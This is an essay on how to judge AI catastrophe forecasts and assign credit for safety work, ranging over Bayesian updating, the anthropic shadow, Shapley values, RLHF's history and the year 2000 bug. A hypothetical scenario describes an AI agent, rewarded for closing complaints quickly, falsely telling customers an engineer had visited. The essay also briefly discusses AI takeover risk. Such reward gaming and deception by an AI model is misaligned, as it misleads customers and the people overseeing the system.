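A quiet outcome barely favours a forecaster who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% over one who put it at 10%, because both expected a quiet outcome, even though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. It is much stronger evidence against a forecast of 95%. Someone who gave equal credence to forecasts of 95% and 1% should afterwards give the 95% forecast only about 5%. Strong enough convictions could survive even this, since someone who had been 99% sure of the 95% forecast over the 1% forecast should still be about 83% sure. It would then be reasonable to ask what justified the initial 99%.

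Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book on superintelligent AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, on behalf of Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They complain that the book lacks the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. That may be fair, but the title looks falsifiable. If someone builds a superintelligent AI and people are still alive decades later, the forecast has done very badly. But a transition in which AI reaches human level and stops there would leave the title untested.

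Ten quiet periods would in principle favour the lower forecast more strongly than one does, and a hundred would nearly settle the matter. But a 10% risk in each of ten periods implies a 65% chance of at least one catastrophe, which is a far more alarming forecast than 10% for the whole transition. Someone who meant 10% in total, spread evenly, was forecasting about 1% per period. If the rival forecast was 0.1% in total, the likelihood ratio after ten quiet periods is again 0.90, so dividing one transition into smaller periods adds no evidence.

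There may be only one transition, and the periods may not be independent either. If developers use the same safety methods on ten generations of AI, a flaw in those methods could affect all ten.

### What a published risk figure assumes

To use a published forecast in this calculation, we need to know whether it describes the risk with or without safety work. A 10% residual risk, which takes safety work into account, means that a quiet outcome was 90% likely. A 10% baseline risk means that a quiet outcome would have been 90% likely without any safety work, and the forecaster may have thought that safety work made it much more likely. People who quote these figures often don't say which risk they mean.

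Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction or anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential.) He explains that his estimates already allow for people taking the risks seriously and making substantial efforts to reduce them, and that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. So his 1 in 10 is the risk he expects to remain after those efforts, and anyone who cites it as the danger that safety work has to remove is counting the effect of that work twice.

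Ord roughly indicates how much he allows for humanity's response to the risks. His estimate for all existential risks together is 1 in 6, the same as Russian roulette with one bullet. He suggests that humanity was perhaps heading for a game with two bullets but expects people to remove one in time, which would put the total at about 1 in 3 without that response. He doesn't say how much of the difference belongs to AI, so the book doesn't give a business-as-usual figure for AI alone.

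Ord's 1 in 10 estimate also depends on how likely people are to create something more intelligent than humanity. In a podcast interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris published in 2020 as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he put the chance of that happening this century at about 50%. If it did happen, he thought humanity had an 80% chance of surviving the transition and staying in charge of its future. Multiplying 50% by the remaining 20% gives 10%. After such a transition, the 20% is therefore the estimate to test. Ord gave a quiet outcome an 80% chance, and a rival who put the risk at 1% would have given it 99%, a ratio of about 0.81. This would count against Ord a little, but he also thought a good outcome was four times as likely as a bad one. If nobody builds such an AI this century, the 20% will not have been tested.

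Surveys need the same care. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20%. He then asked how likely the same loss was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30%.

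Bensinger asked people to compare the actual future, including whatever safety research people end up doing, with one in which humanity made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for two hundred years. The 20% therefore describes how far people expected the real effort to fall short, not the risk if nobody did any safety research. We can't work out from the answers how much good the real effort would do.

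An uneventful transition also would not necessarily prove anyone in the survey wrong. One person pointed out that a future could be far better than the present and still be drastically worse than it could have been. Someone with that in mind could answer 50% and still expect no catastrophe.

The figures are also uncertain. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke et al., 2021) reports on an August 2020 survey that went to 135 researchers and got 75 replies. The survey asked about existential catastrophe from AI in general, without Bensinger's restriction to particular causes. A broader question should get higher answers, but the median was only 10%. The two surveys reached different people and defined catastrophe a little differently, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, it would be unwise to put much weight on whether an expert said 10% or 30%, and a quiet outcome would be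 only weak evidence for one figure over the other.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects to assigning probabilities to AI catastrophe at all. Someone may know how a particular alignment method fails, but no tested model connects that finding to a "15% chance of extinction". During the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, researchers put hospital data into models and could check the results against actual deaths. This is a good reason to distrust any precise answer from Bayes' rule here. But it does little to support the claim that a quiet outcome proves the danger was small, because that claim also depends on an assumption about how likely a quiet outcome would have been if the danger had been large.

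A forecaster may also revise a risk estimate before the outcome arrives, either because people have changed the risk or because they have learned more about it. Ord illustrates both with climate change in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from 2024. People have lowered the risk by emitting less carbon than they would have under business as usual. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The narrower range made extreme warming look less likely, but only because scientists had learned that the planet was safer than they feared.

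With climate change, people can measure emissions and study the planet's sensitivity separately, so they can tell how much of the good news came from each. Nobody has a comparable pair of measurements for AI. In the same talk, Ord called the changes in AI risk mixed and said none of his rounded figures had moved very far.

### Warnings that come early

Alexander argues in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* that an early quiet period, such as Krishnan's quiet year, should reassure us very little. He imagines a patient who wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows if it's safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and again at 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

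Alexander thinks critics of AI safety reason like the patient. They say safety advocates worried about models trained with 10²³ computing operations, then about models trained with 10²⁴, and were wrong both times, so nobody should listen when they worry about 10²⁵. But a warning that something might happen at the next step isn't wrong just because it doesn't happen.

He works out the numbers for a different case, the fear that sending Ukraine new kinds of weapons would provoke Russia into using a nuclear one. Suppose each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike under one theory and no chance under another, and that we start out thinking the two theories equally likely. After three new weapons and no strike, the probability of the first theory has fallen only from 50% to 48.5%.

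Alexander limits the argument to dangers that increase with some other quantity, as the risk of poisoning increases with the dose. He sees no reason for the chance of a dictatorship to rise with each election, so the argument doesn't excuse his character Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will become dictators if they win. When a predicted danger doesn't occur, we should also lose trust faster in someone who gave it a 98% chance than in someone who gave it 2%. Suppose you give equal weight to Penny's estimate of 90% and your own of almost zero, so you start at 45%. After three Republican terms without a dictatorship, your estimate should fall to 0.09%.

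Skeptics can object that this reasoning excuses every missed warning, since someone can always claim the harm will appear at a higher dose. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You*, a partisan newsletter article, makes the same complaint about predicted layoffs, which it says alarmists can always call "merely delayed".

The doctor can answer this objection if he says how high the lethal dose could be. Suppose he divides the possible doses into ten steps. He thinks there is a 10% chance that none is lethal and a 90% chance that the drug becomes lethal at one of them, each step being equally likely. His beliefs should then change as follows.

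| Harmless doses so far | Chance that a lethal dose lies ahead | Chance that the next dose kills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 3 | 86% | 12% |
| 6 | 78% | 20% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

The patient is right that each harmless dose weakens the case against the drug, and the doctor is right that each new dose is more dangerous than the one before. After six harmless doses, the doctor's general claim is less likely to be true than when he started, but his next warning deserves more attention than his first. If the tenth dose is also harmless, he has been proved wrong. A doctor who says only that some dose must be lethal can never be proved wrong this way, so the skeptics' objection applies fully to him.

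The comparison with a drug also assumes that AI becomes catastrophic at some level of ability, as every drug becomes poisonous at some dose. Skeptics dispute this, and it isn't obvious. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. That seems right, and OpenAI's agents have already hacked Hugging Face. But being able to do harm falls far short of causing a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI will be able to do harm without expecting a catastrophe. AI also differs from a drug in that developers may learn from one model how to make the next one safer, while surviving 250 mg doesn't teach a patient how to survive 500 mg.

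Alexander's argument works well for warnings about the next model, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks the last few years have settled the question. It would be weaker after an uneventful transition, because AI at or above human level would have been in wide use for some time, and the world would already have experienced many of the capability levels that people had warned about. The argument would still apply to warnings about systems far beyond that level.

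### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

People who survive the transition to advanced AI may learn nothing from having survived, because if AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to observe that outcome. This is an observation selection effect, in which the way people get their evidence limits what that evidence could have been.

The problem first came up with natural disasters. Ord told Wiblin and his co-host that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural extinction had a 1% chance of happening each century, the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be much lower. (AI is too new for this record to cover it.)

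Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of disasters that would have left no observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could have observed. In one example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and people have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption.

In a hypothetical set of 200 planets like this, the volcano erupts on 100 during a single period, killing everyone on 90 and leaving survivors on 10. Nothing happens on the other 100. That leaves 110 inhabited planets, of which 10 have an eruption on record. The eruption rate on inhabited planets is therefore 1 in 11, while the true rate is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times higher. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one on record, however dangerous its volcano.

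If we apply this argument to AI and accept it in full, humanity's survival was the only outcome anyone could have observed, whichever explanation is true. All the likelihood ratios for extinction would then equal 1. Luck would stay at 25% in the first table, and survival would not count against a forecast that gave extinction a 95% probability. *A Pin and a Balloon*, a paper that accepts the shadow, goes further and suggests that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue and that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an over-inflated balloon.

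Thomas (2024) makes the most thorough objection in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could easily have had different evidence. For example, suppose a man plays Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver that is equally likely to hold one bullet or five, and he survives. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still think the odds are five to one that the gun held one bullet.

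Thomas makes the point with Jill, who lives on Mars and studies the Earth. She would have survived to see a fatal eruption here, so she can treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything that Jill knows about its history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas can't see how that could be evidence about volcanoes. So Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

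Thomas also explains why the factor of 5.5 misleads when the record is long. Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would produce, but a planet whose people have survived for a very long time is probably one where eruptions are rare. Over a long record these two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a reliable guide to the true rate. He says that looking only at the first effect is a form of base-rate neglect, like ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test for it.

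An earlier post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concluded that the simple estimate from past frequencies is probably fine, though its author worried that he might be missing something, since many smart people accepted the anthropic shadow. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* restates the problem without observers. Someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times, and if it ever lands heads, there is some chance that they paint a blue tile red. Once you have counted the heads, you learn nothing more about the coin from the tile's colour.

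With AI there may be no flips to count. If any AI catastrophe would kill everyone, our only evidence would be the tile, and it would still be blue. On Thomas's view, that is ordinary evidence of a low risk, so the calculations earlier in this section stand, and the outcome counts strongly against the forecaster who said 95%. But his argument gives skeptics no support beyond those calculations, because he says a long record should make Jack confident, and one transition is a very short record.

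Thomas's argument seems the stronger one, both intuitively and on careful analysis, though he admits that it depends on disputed choices about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Even if he is wrong, the anthropic shadow covers only catastrophes that leave no observers. Survivors could still observe a permanent loss of control to AI or a disaster that killed a billion people.

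Selection can still mislead people who choose their examples badly. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because he picked people who had survived. If he had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, he would have learned a lot.

*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) applies a similar idea to precautions. It compares a civilization that tracks and deflects asteroids with one that ignores them. If an asteroid hits the careless civilization, nobody is left to admit the mistake; otherwise, its people conclude that ignoring asteroids works. If a thousand careless civilizations each had a 10% chance of destruction, about 900 would survive, and all of them could report a perfect record.

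The essay concludes that we should be very suspicious when neglect appears to have worked. That is good advice, but we don't need the anthropic shadow to justify it. Each careless civilization had a 90% chance of surviving, so its survival was only weak evidence that asteroids were harmless, just as a quiet outcome is weak evidence against a 10% forecast of catastrophe. The careful civilization has better evidence because it tracked the asteroids it deflected and can work out how many would have hit.

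## Who deserves credit for a disaster that did not happen

A fielder catches a ball that was heading toward a window, but a brick wall in front of the window would have stopped it anyway. Did the fielder save the window? The philosopher Michael McDermott raised this puzzle in 1995, and John Collins discussed it in 2000 as "preemptive prevention", which means preventing something that a backup would have prevented anyway. People who claim credit for an uneventful transition to advanced AI are in the fielder's position if ordinary engineering would have stopped the catastrophe without them.

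In *Causation as Influence*, David Lewis (2004) considers whether a fielder who stops a ball in front of a wall has protected the window behind it. We can credit the fielder, because something kept the ball from the window and the ball never touched the wall. But the wall would have protected the window anyway, which is a reason to deny the fielder credit. Lewis thought we could reasonably give either answer, and that a theory of causation should explain why we waver.

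Collins, Hall and Paul tell the story with a second catcher instead of a wall in *Counterfactuals and Causation* (2004). Billy throws a baseball at a window and Suzy catches it, while her friend Sally stands behind her, ready to catch it if she misses. Many people say that Suzy saved the window, since Sally just stood there, but others are less sure. People find it even harder to credit Suzy if a brick wall replaces Sally, because Billy's throw never put the window in danger. The window would have survived without Suzy in both versions, so its survival can't explain why people judge them differently.

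Lewis takes his explanation from Collins, who suggested that our intuitions depend on how far-fetched it seems that the ball could have got past the backup. Sally might have dropped the ball, but to get past the wall it would have had to fly over and come down on the other side, or smash through the bricks.

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, would treat Suzy's catch like other cases with a backup. One method he describes holds fixed what the backup actually did. Sally caught nothing, so we ask what would have happened if Suzy had missed and Sally had still caught nothing. The window would have broken, so Suzy saved it. But if the backup's failure is too remote to take seriously, Hitchcock would leave the backup out of the model, and then Suzy's catch did not save the window.

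In the argument about AI, the fielder is safety work and the wall is ordinary engineering. A skeptic thinks that customers, courts and insurers form a brick wall, while someone more worried thinks they are like Sally, who may be distracted. They could agree about every event in the transition and still disagree about who deserves credit, because they disagree about the baseline risk. Lewis could decline to choose between their answers, but we can do a little better by using probabilities. If the wall stops 999 balls in 1,000, the catch lowered the chance of a broken window by a tenth of a percentage point. If Sally drops one ball in four, the catch lowered it by 25 points.

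We are much less forgiving when someone causes harm. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, describes Suzy breaking a bottle with a rock while Billy stands by, ready to throw his own if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken anyway, but nobody thinks that excuses Suzy. On Lewis's original account, her throw caused the break because the rock's flight connects the two, with each stage depending on the one before. A catch leaves only the absence of a ball beyond the fielder's hand, and it's doubtful whether that absence did anything for the window. This may be partly why people find it easier to blame someone for a disaster than to thank someone for preventing one.

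### Two ways to divide the credit

Suppose we somehow knew how likely an AI catastrophe was under each combination of precautions. These numbers are invented.

| Precautions | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Ordinary engineering alone | 10% |
| Safety work alone | 20% |
| Both | 5% |

Together the two kinds of precaution lower the risk by 45 percentage points. One way to divide the credit is by counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without one contributor. Without safety work the risk would have been 10% instead of 5%, so safety work gets 5 points. Without ordinary engineering it would have been 20%, so ordinary engineering gets 15. These add up to 20 points, which leaves the other 25 unassigned.

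Those 25 points are the part of the reduction that either kind of precaution could have produced alone. Philosophers discuss the same difficulty using a case in which Billy and Suzy throw rocks that hit a window at the same instant, each hard enough to break it. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the window. Collins and colleagues think we might accept that neither throw was a cause, but should not be happy to conclude that the breakage had no cause.

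The Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides all the credit for a reduction in risk among the contributors. If they join one at a time, each earns credit for the further reduction they bring. A contributor's share is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | Ordinary engineering | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
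| Ordinary engineering first | 40 | 5 |
| Safety work first | 15 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley credit) | 27.5 | 17.5 |

The two averages add up to 45. With two contributors, each gets their counterfactual contribution plus half of the 25 points that either could have supplied alone. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. It shares out the whole total, treats interchangeable contributors equally and gives nothing to anyone who never makes a difference. If the same people take part in two projects, each person's credit for the two combined is the sum of their credit for each project.

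Counterfactual contribution is the right measure for decisions. A donor who is confident that companies will do the ordinary engineering anyway should expect funding safety work to reduce the risk by 5 points, not 17.5. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a fixed reward afterwards, such as a government prize.

In 100 histories with both ordinary engineering and safety work, about 95 would be quiet, and about 90 would have been quiet with ordinary engineering alone. So if safety work never caused a catastrophe that wouldn't otherwise have happened, it made the difference in only about 5 of the 95 quiet histories. An advocate who says "we saved the world" after a quiet outcome is therefore probably wrong, even on numbers that favour safety work. But if the catastrophe would have killed all eight billion people, lowering its probability by five percentage points saved 400 million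 lives on average, which is more than enough to justify the work.

Shapley credit has two weaknesses here. First, it gives equal weight to both orders, though it's hard to imagine a world where people do careful research on AI takeover but nobody fixes bugs for paying customers. If ordinary engineering always comes before safety work, the split is 40 to 5. Second, the calculation depends on the 20% figure for safety work alone, which nobody could estimate with any confidence.

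The other weakness is that the result depends on how we count the contributors. Suppose two organizations do the same safety work, and either could have done all of it. The four risks in the table don't change, but there are now three contributors, who can join in six different orders. Ordinary engineering falls to 23.3 points and the two safety organizations get 10.8 each, so the total credit for safety work rises from 17.5 to 21.7 just because the work was duplicated. Under the counterfactual rule, each safety organization now gets nothing, since the other would have done the work without it. That is a fair answer for a donor considering a grant to one of them, but it would be absurd to shut both down because of it.

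### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Both rules assume that we can tell safety work from ordinary engineering. The hardest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models into products people wanted to use. Developers show people pairs of answers from a model and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then train the original model to produce answers the second model scores highly.

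Safety researchers did much of the early work on training AI with human feedback. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, which included Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Someone watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one about 900 times, which took less than an hour and meant nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip. OpenAI presented this as a step towards safe AI, because a system that pursues a badly written goal can do things nobody wanted.

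OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that human raters preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, was also trained with the method.

There is good evidence that companies would have developed something similar without the safety researchers. Nearly a decade before the backflip, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas had people train a Tetris-playing program by signalling approval or disapproval, because they wanted ordinary users to be able to teach machines. By early 2022 Google had a chatbot called LaMDA that wrote several replies and chose among them using a model trained on people's ratings. This was an attempt to solve much the same problem without reinforcement learning. Any company that saw raters prefer a small model to one a hundred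 times its size had an obvious commercial reason to try the method.

The evidence on the other side is mostly about timing. The Tetris work was public for years, and no large company turned it into a way of training language models before OpenAI did. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists that had not been through RLHF, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days because it produced confident nonsense. ChatGPT appeared less than two weeks later. The comparison is imperfect, since the two systems differed in many ways and ChatGPT made things up too, but it suggests that a company with plenty of money and talent could still leave out RLHF. Rivals rushed to copy ChatGPT, which shows that they wanted the method once they had seen it work, but this is weaker evidence that they would have found it themselves.

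My best reading of this would be that... 

companies would probably have developed RLHF or something close to it, but some years later. Safety researchers can then claim credit for the years gained. Those years did little to prevent a catastrophe directly, since the models of the time weren't capable of causing one, so their value depends on what people learned from having the method early.

How we classify RLHF also changes the numbers, even though the method and its effects stay the same. Suppose RLHF accounts for 4 of the 5 percentage points by which safety work lowered the risk in the invented example. If we decide that companies would have had it in time anyway, it counts as ordinary engineering. The baseline risk then falls from 10% to 6%, and safety work's counterfactual contribution falls from 5 points to 1.

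Lewis thought that historians mostly avoid questions like this. He argued that over any long interval we can know almost nothing about what would have happened otherwise, so historians trace the chain of causes that actually occurred. On that approach, safety researchers have a strong claim to credit for RLHF, because the chain from the backflip to ChatGPT is easy to follow. But the same chain continues from ChatGPT to the rush of investment, which safety researchers may be less keen to take credit for.

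### Did safety advocates speed AI up?

Some critics blame safety advocates for starting the race they now warn about. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors. Elon Musk, who had publicly warned about AI, helped found OpenAI in 2015. People who left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling one of his fiercest critics, but he was present when the founders made that decision.

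Hitchcock has an example that fits this accusation well. An assistant bodyguard puts an antidote in his employer's coffee. His friend, who would not have poisoned the coffee without the antidote in it, then adds poison so that the assistant will seem to have foiled an assassination. The employer drinks the coffee and survives. Many people, though far from all, deny that the antidote saved him. Hitchcock's explanation is that in a real case of prevention, the threat doesn't depend on the person who prevents it.

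If people founded AI companies only because they believed they could make AI safe, their safety work resembles the antidote. A founder can reply that somebody else was going to poison the coffee anyway, because Google had the money, researchers and computers to build advanced AI and would have done so eventually. Whether that reply works depends on what would have happened without the safety movement.

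The researcher David Manheim has imagined such a world, in which nobody influential worries about advanced AI and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies develop language models slowly and sell them as a dull cloud service. Training runs reach the scale of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, only in 2025. When a telecoms company rewards its AI agent for closing complaints quickly, the agent starts falsely telling customers that an engineer has already visited. Companies respond to such failures with dashboards. Eventually they train models on human preferences, which reduces customer complaints, and market the result as "variance control".

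Then investment catches up. Chips have improved, so the companies can scale up very fast, and by 2028 AI systems are making decisions throughout logistics and finance. People start to treat safety as urgent when it is probably too late. In this history, the absence of a safety movement delays AI at first, but the dangerous period is shorter and fewer people are ready for it.

Manheim says that "none of this is evidence". He considers the usual alternative, in which AI would have come later and left everyone more time, just as fictional, and offers the story as a caution against it. That is a fair use of the story, but its ending depends on nobody giving an effective warning for decades, which seems unlikely. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might one day take control, and agents that lie to customers would probably have led someone else to the same idea.

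One commenter on Manheim's story guessed that the world of 2025 would have looked much the same without Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom or anyone like them, with AI perhaps six months to a year behind. The idea of thinking machines was already widespread in films, philosophy courses and the forecasts of writers such as Ray Kurzweil. If that guess is right, safety advocates deserve only a little blame for speeding up AI. They may also deserve less credit for the safety work, since someone else might have started that too.

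In the invented example, the 10% baseline was the risk if only the safety work disappeared and everything else stayed the same. The safety work reduced that risk to 5%. If the whole movement had never existed, there might also have been fewer companies racing each other, and the risk might have been 8%. The movement's net contribution would then be a reduction of 3 points instead of 5. If the risk without the movement would have been 4%, the movement raised the risk by a point overall, although its safety work still reduced the risk by 5 points under the conditions the movement had helped create.

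Someone could think it was a mistake to inspire these companies and still want them to employ more safety researchers. The companies already exist, and firing the researchers wouldn't change that.

### Warning, working and paying

Credit for safety work is also easier to discuss if we separate the people who gave the warning, the people who did the work and the people who paid for it. Suppose the whole 5-point reduction would have been lost if any one of these groups had been missing. Each group then has a counterfactual contribution of 5 points, for a total of 15. Counterfactual contributions add up to more than the actual reduction when contributors all depend on one another, and to less when they can replace one another. Shapley credit would divide the 5 points equally, giving each group about 1.7.

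People who warn of a real danger deserve credit for seeing it before others did. Even an accurate warning prevents nothing unless someone acts on it, and how much it changes depends on who else would have given it, and when. If someone else would have given the same warning two years later with the same influence, the first person to warn deserves credit only for the warning coming two years earlier.

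People whose work helps prevent a disaster need not have believed the warnings about it. An engineer whose power grid defences stop a rogue AI may have thought the idea of such an attack was silly. She would deserve credit for the protection but not for her opinion. Someone who correctly predicted the attack but did nothing about it would deserve credit only for the prediction.

Some of the work may consist of not doing something, such as holding back a dangerous model, and it is hard to say when restraint deserves credit. Collins and colleagues imagine that Suzy is sad because Billy failed to meet her for lunch. Bill Gates also failed to turn up and give her $10 million, which would have cheered her up, but it seems absurd to call that a cause of her sadness. Lewis accepted that such absences are causes and thought we just rarely have reason to mention them. He pointed out that an absence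 of nerve gas is keeping all of us alive. Similarly, a bakery deserves no credit for never releasing a dangerous AI model, but a company that had one ready and expected to make billions from it deserves a good deal for holding it back.

Funding is the easiest contribution to measure and possibly the easiest to replace. If a second donor would have funded the same laboratory, the first donor's real contribution is whatever the second donor funded instead. Much of the money doesn't come from donors. When an AI company pays its safety team from subscription revenue, the money comes from customers, most of whom subscribed for help with everyday tasks such as email rather than to support safety work.

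Some developers may benefit for free from safety methods that their rivals publish, much as some countries may have avoided year 2000 computer failures because of repairs that others had paid for. A careless company could then match a careful one's clean record while spending less, and cite that record as proof that the careful company had wasted its money.

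## Three earlier dangers that passed: the year 2000 bug, recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

Some countries spent little on the year 2000 bug and had little trouble, and people still argue about whether they benefited from other countries' repairs or were never in much danger. In the 1970s, biologists warned about their own recombinant DNA experiments and chemists warned that spray cans could damage the ozone layer, and neither disaster arrived. There is much less argument now about recombinant DNA and hardly any about the ozone layer, mostly because of the evidence collected on them.

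### The year 2000 bug

A computer that stores years as two digits works out the age of someone born in 1960 by subtracting 60 from the last two digits of the current year. It gets 39 in 1999 but minus 60 in 2000, which it stores as 00. Martyn Thomas explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that two digits made sense in the 1960s, when storage was expensive and data often came on punched cards with 80 columns. Programmers didn't expect anyone to be using their work forty years later.

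Two-digit years caused errors well before 2000. In 1992 a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because a computer had stored her birth year as "88". Programmers could fix such errors by storing all four digits. They could also program the computer to read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999, which was cheaper but would fail again later.

Software always has many faults, and people usually fix them as they turn up. The year 2000 bug was frightening because it could hit many systems on the same night, including backups with the same design as the systems they were meant to replace. Engineers also worried about the chips inside lifts, pipelines and power stations, which were hard to find and harder to repair.

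Estimates of the worldwide cost of the year 2000 bug are unreliable and run from about $300 billion to over $500 billion. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) cites $320 billion from the research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) and $500 billion from a Newsweek journalist. Gartner, another research firm, had forecast as much as $600 billion. Some of this money bought equipment that organizations would have bought a year or two later anyway, so the bug itself cost less than these totals suggest.

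Some systems did fail. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a hundred-year rental. About 900 families in South Korea lost their heating. The Pentagon couldn't process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, though the cause was a botched repair. The most serious failure Thomas describes was in Britain, where a computer system used in nine hospitals began getting women's dates of birth wrong. More than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results from tests for Down's syndrome, and women at high risk were told they needed no further testing.

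Most failures were much less serious. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that 80% were insignificant, 16% interrupted a service briefly and 4% interrupted one significantly. But nobody had a reliable count. Many failures blamed on the bug were everyday faults, according to Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's*, but the chairman of the Senate committee said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people overseas had been too embarrassed to mention their problems.

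### The countries that did little

The Australian economist John Quiggin was one of the few skeptics of the year 2000 bug to publish his doubts before 1 January 2000. In *An echo of Y2K* (2009), he recalls that self-described global warming skeptics mostly went along with the prevailing view until the date had passed, then regularly cited the bug in their arguments.

In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues mainly by comparing those who prepared thoroughly with those who did little. Italy's official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and its repairs covered only critical systems. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. A British group called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year, but those countries had no serious trouble. Most of the small firms and schools in English-speaking countries that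 had done nothing also had no serious trouble. South Korea and Russia seemed to avoid it despite doing little, even according to an article in The Conversation that defends the repairs.

This is much better evidence than the quiet night alone. If unrepaired systems were going to bring down a modern economy, the places with the most unrepaired systems should have suffered most. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted. He would have repaired the few systems that could never be allowed to stop and used "fix on failure" for the rest, repairing faults only after they appeared.

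Quiggin also thinks the evidence was available by mid-1999. Gartner expected 35% of the failures to occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. A quiet 1999 was good evidence against a collapse, but an estimate of zero goes a little too far, because rare failures can easily be absent for a year and large organizations had already made many repairs by then.

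Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, reached a similar view after starting out worried. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption at 5% and the chance of no measurable economic damage at only 20%. He had bought a secluded house with a well, partly because he thought the bug might cause civil unrest. The university then asked its departments and colleges to list and check their systems. On 11 December, Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* that none of the faults found so far would have seriously harmed the university's work, even if everyone had ignored them until January. For example, if an electronic door failed, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. By then the well at his house had broken, and he wasn't sure he would repair it.

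Anderson's survey is valuable because he wrote before the outcome and had started out worried. But he was studying a university, which can postpone its lectures, and he still thought a large company might collapse. Some of the university's most expensive equipment, including medical and scientific scanners, would have failed if the manufacturers hadn't sent software patches in time. His survey therefore shows that the university's own effort achieved little once its suppliers had fixed their products.

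### Four replies to the skeptics

Defenders of the repairs say that patches protected even people who did nothing to prepare, because software companies sent the same corrections around the world. Umpleby thinks something similar happened in Italy. The national coordinator, appointed in late 1998, had no office, staff or budget for several months. When he began checking with the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Apparently multinational companies that depended on the utilities had been working with them, and nobody had thought to tell the government.

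Quiggin isn't persuaded, because officials had claimed that someone needed to check vast numbers of individual devices, and a patch from a distant supplier wouldn't do that. He also asks why, if Italy could rely on other people's repairs, Australia shouldn't have done the same. Umpleby can partly answer the first point, since only six to eight companies made the control systems that caused the most concern in power grids, water networks and pipelines. The second point is harder to answer, because the fact that somebody had to write the patches doesn't justify having every office in Australia check devices such as microwave ovens.

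The Senate committee's list of failures gives a little evidence of what the patches did. Some shops that hadn't installed a free upgrade to their card software charged customers twice. A trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade couldn't open its accounts. Lift and air-conditioning controls failed in government buildings in Kazakhstan for the same reason. So the patches prevented failures, but ones that people could fix afterwards, which fits Quiggin's view fairly well.

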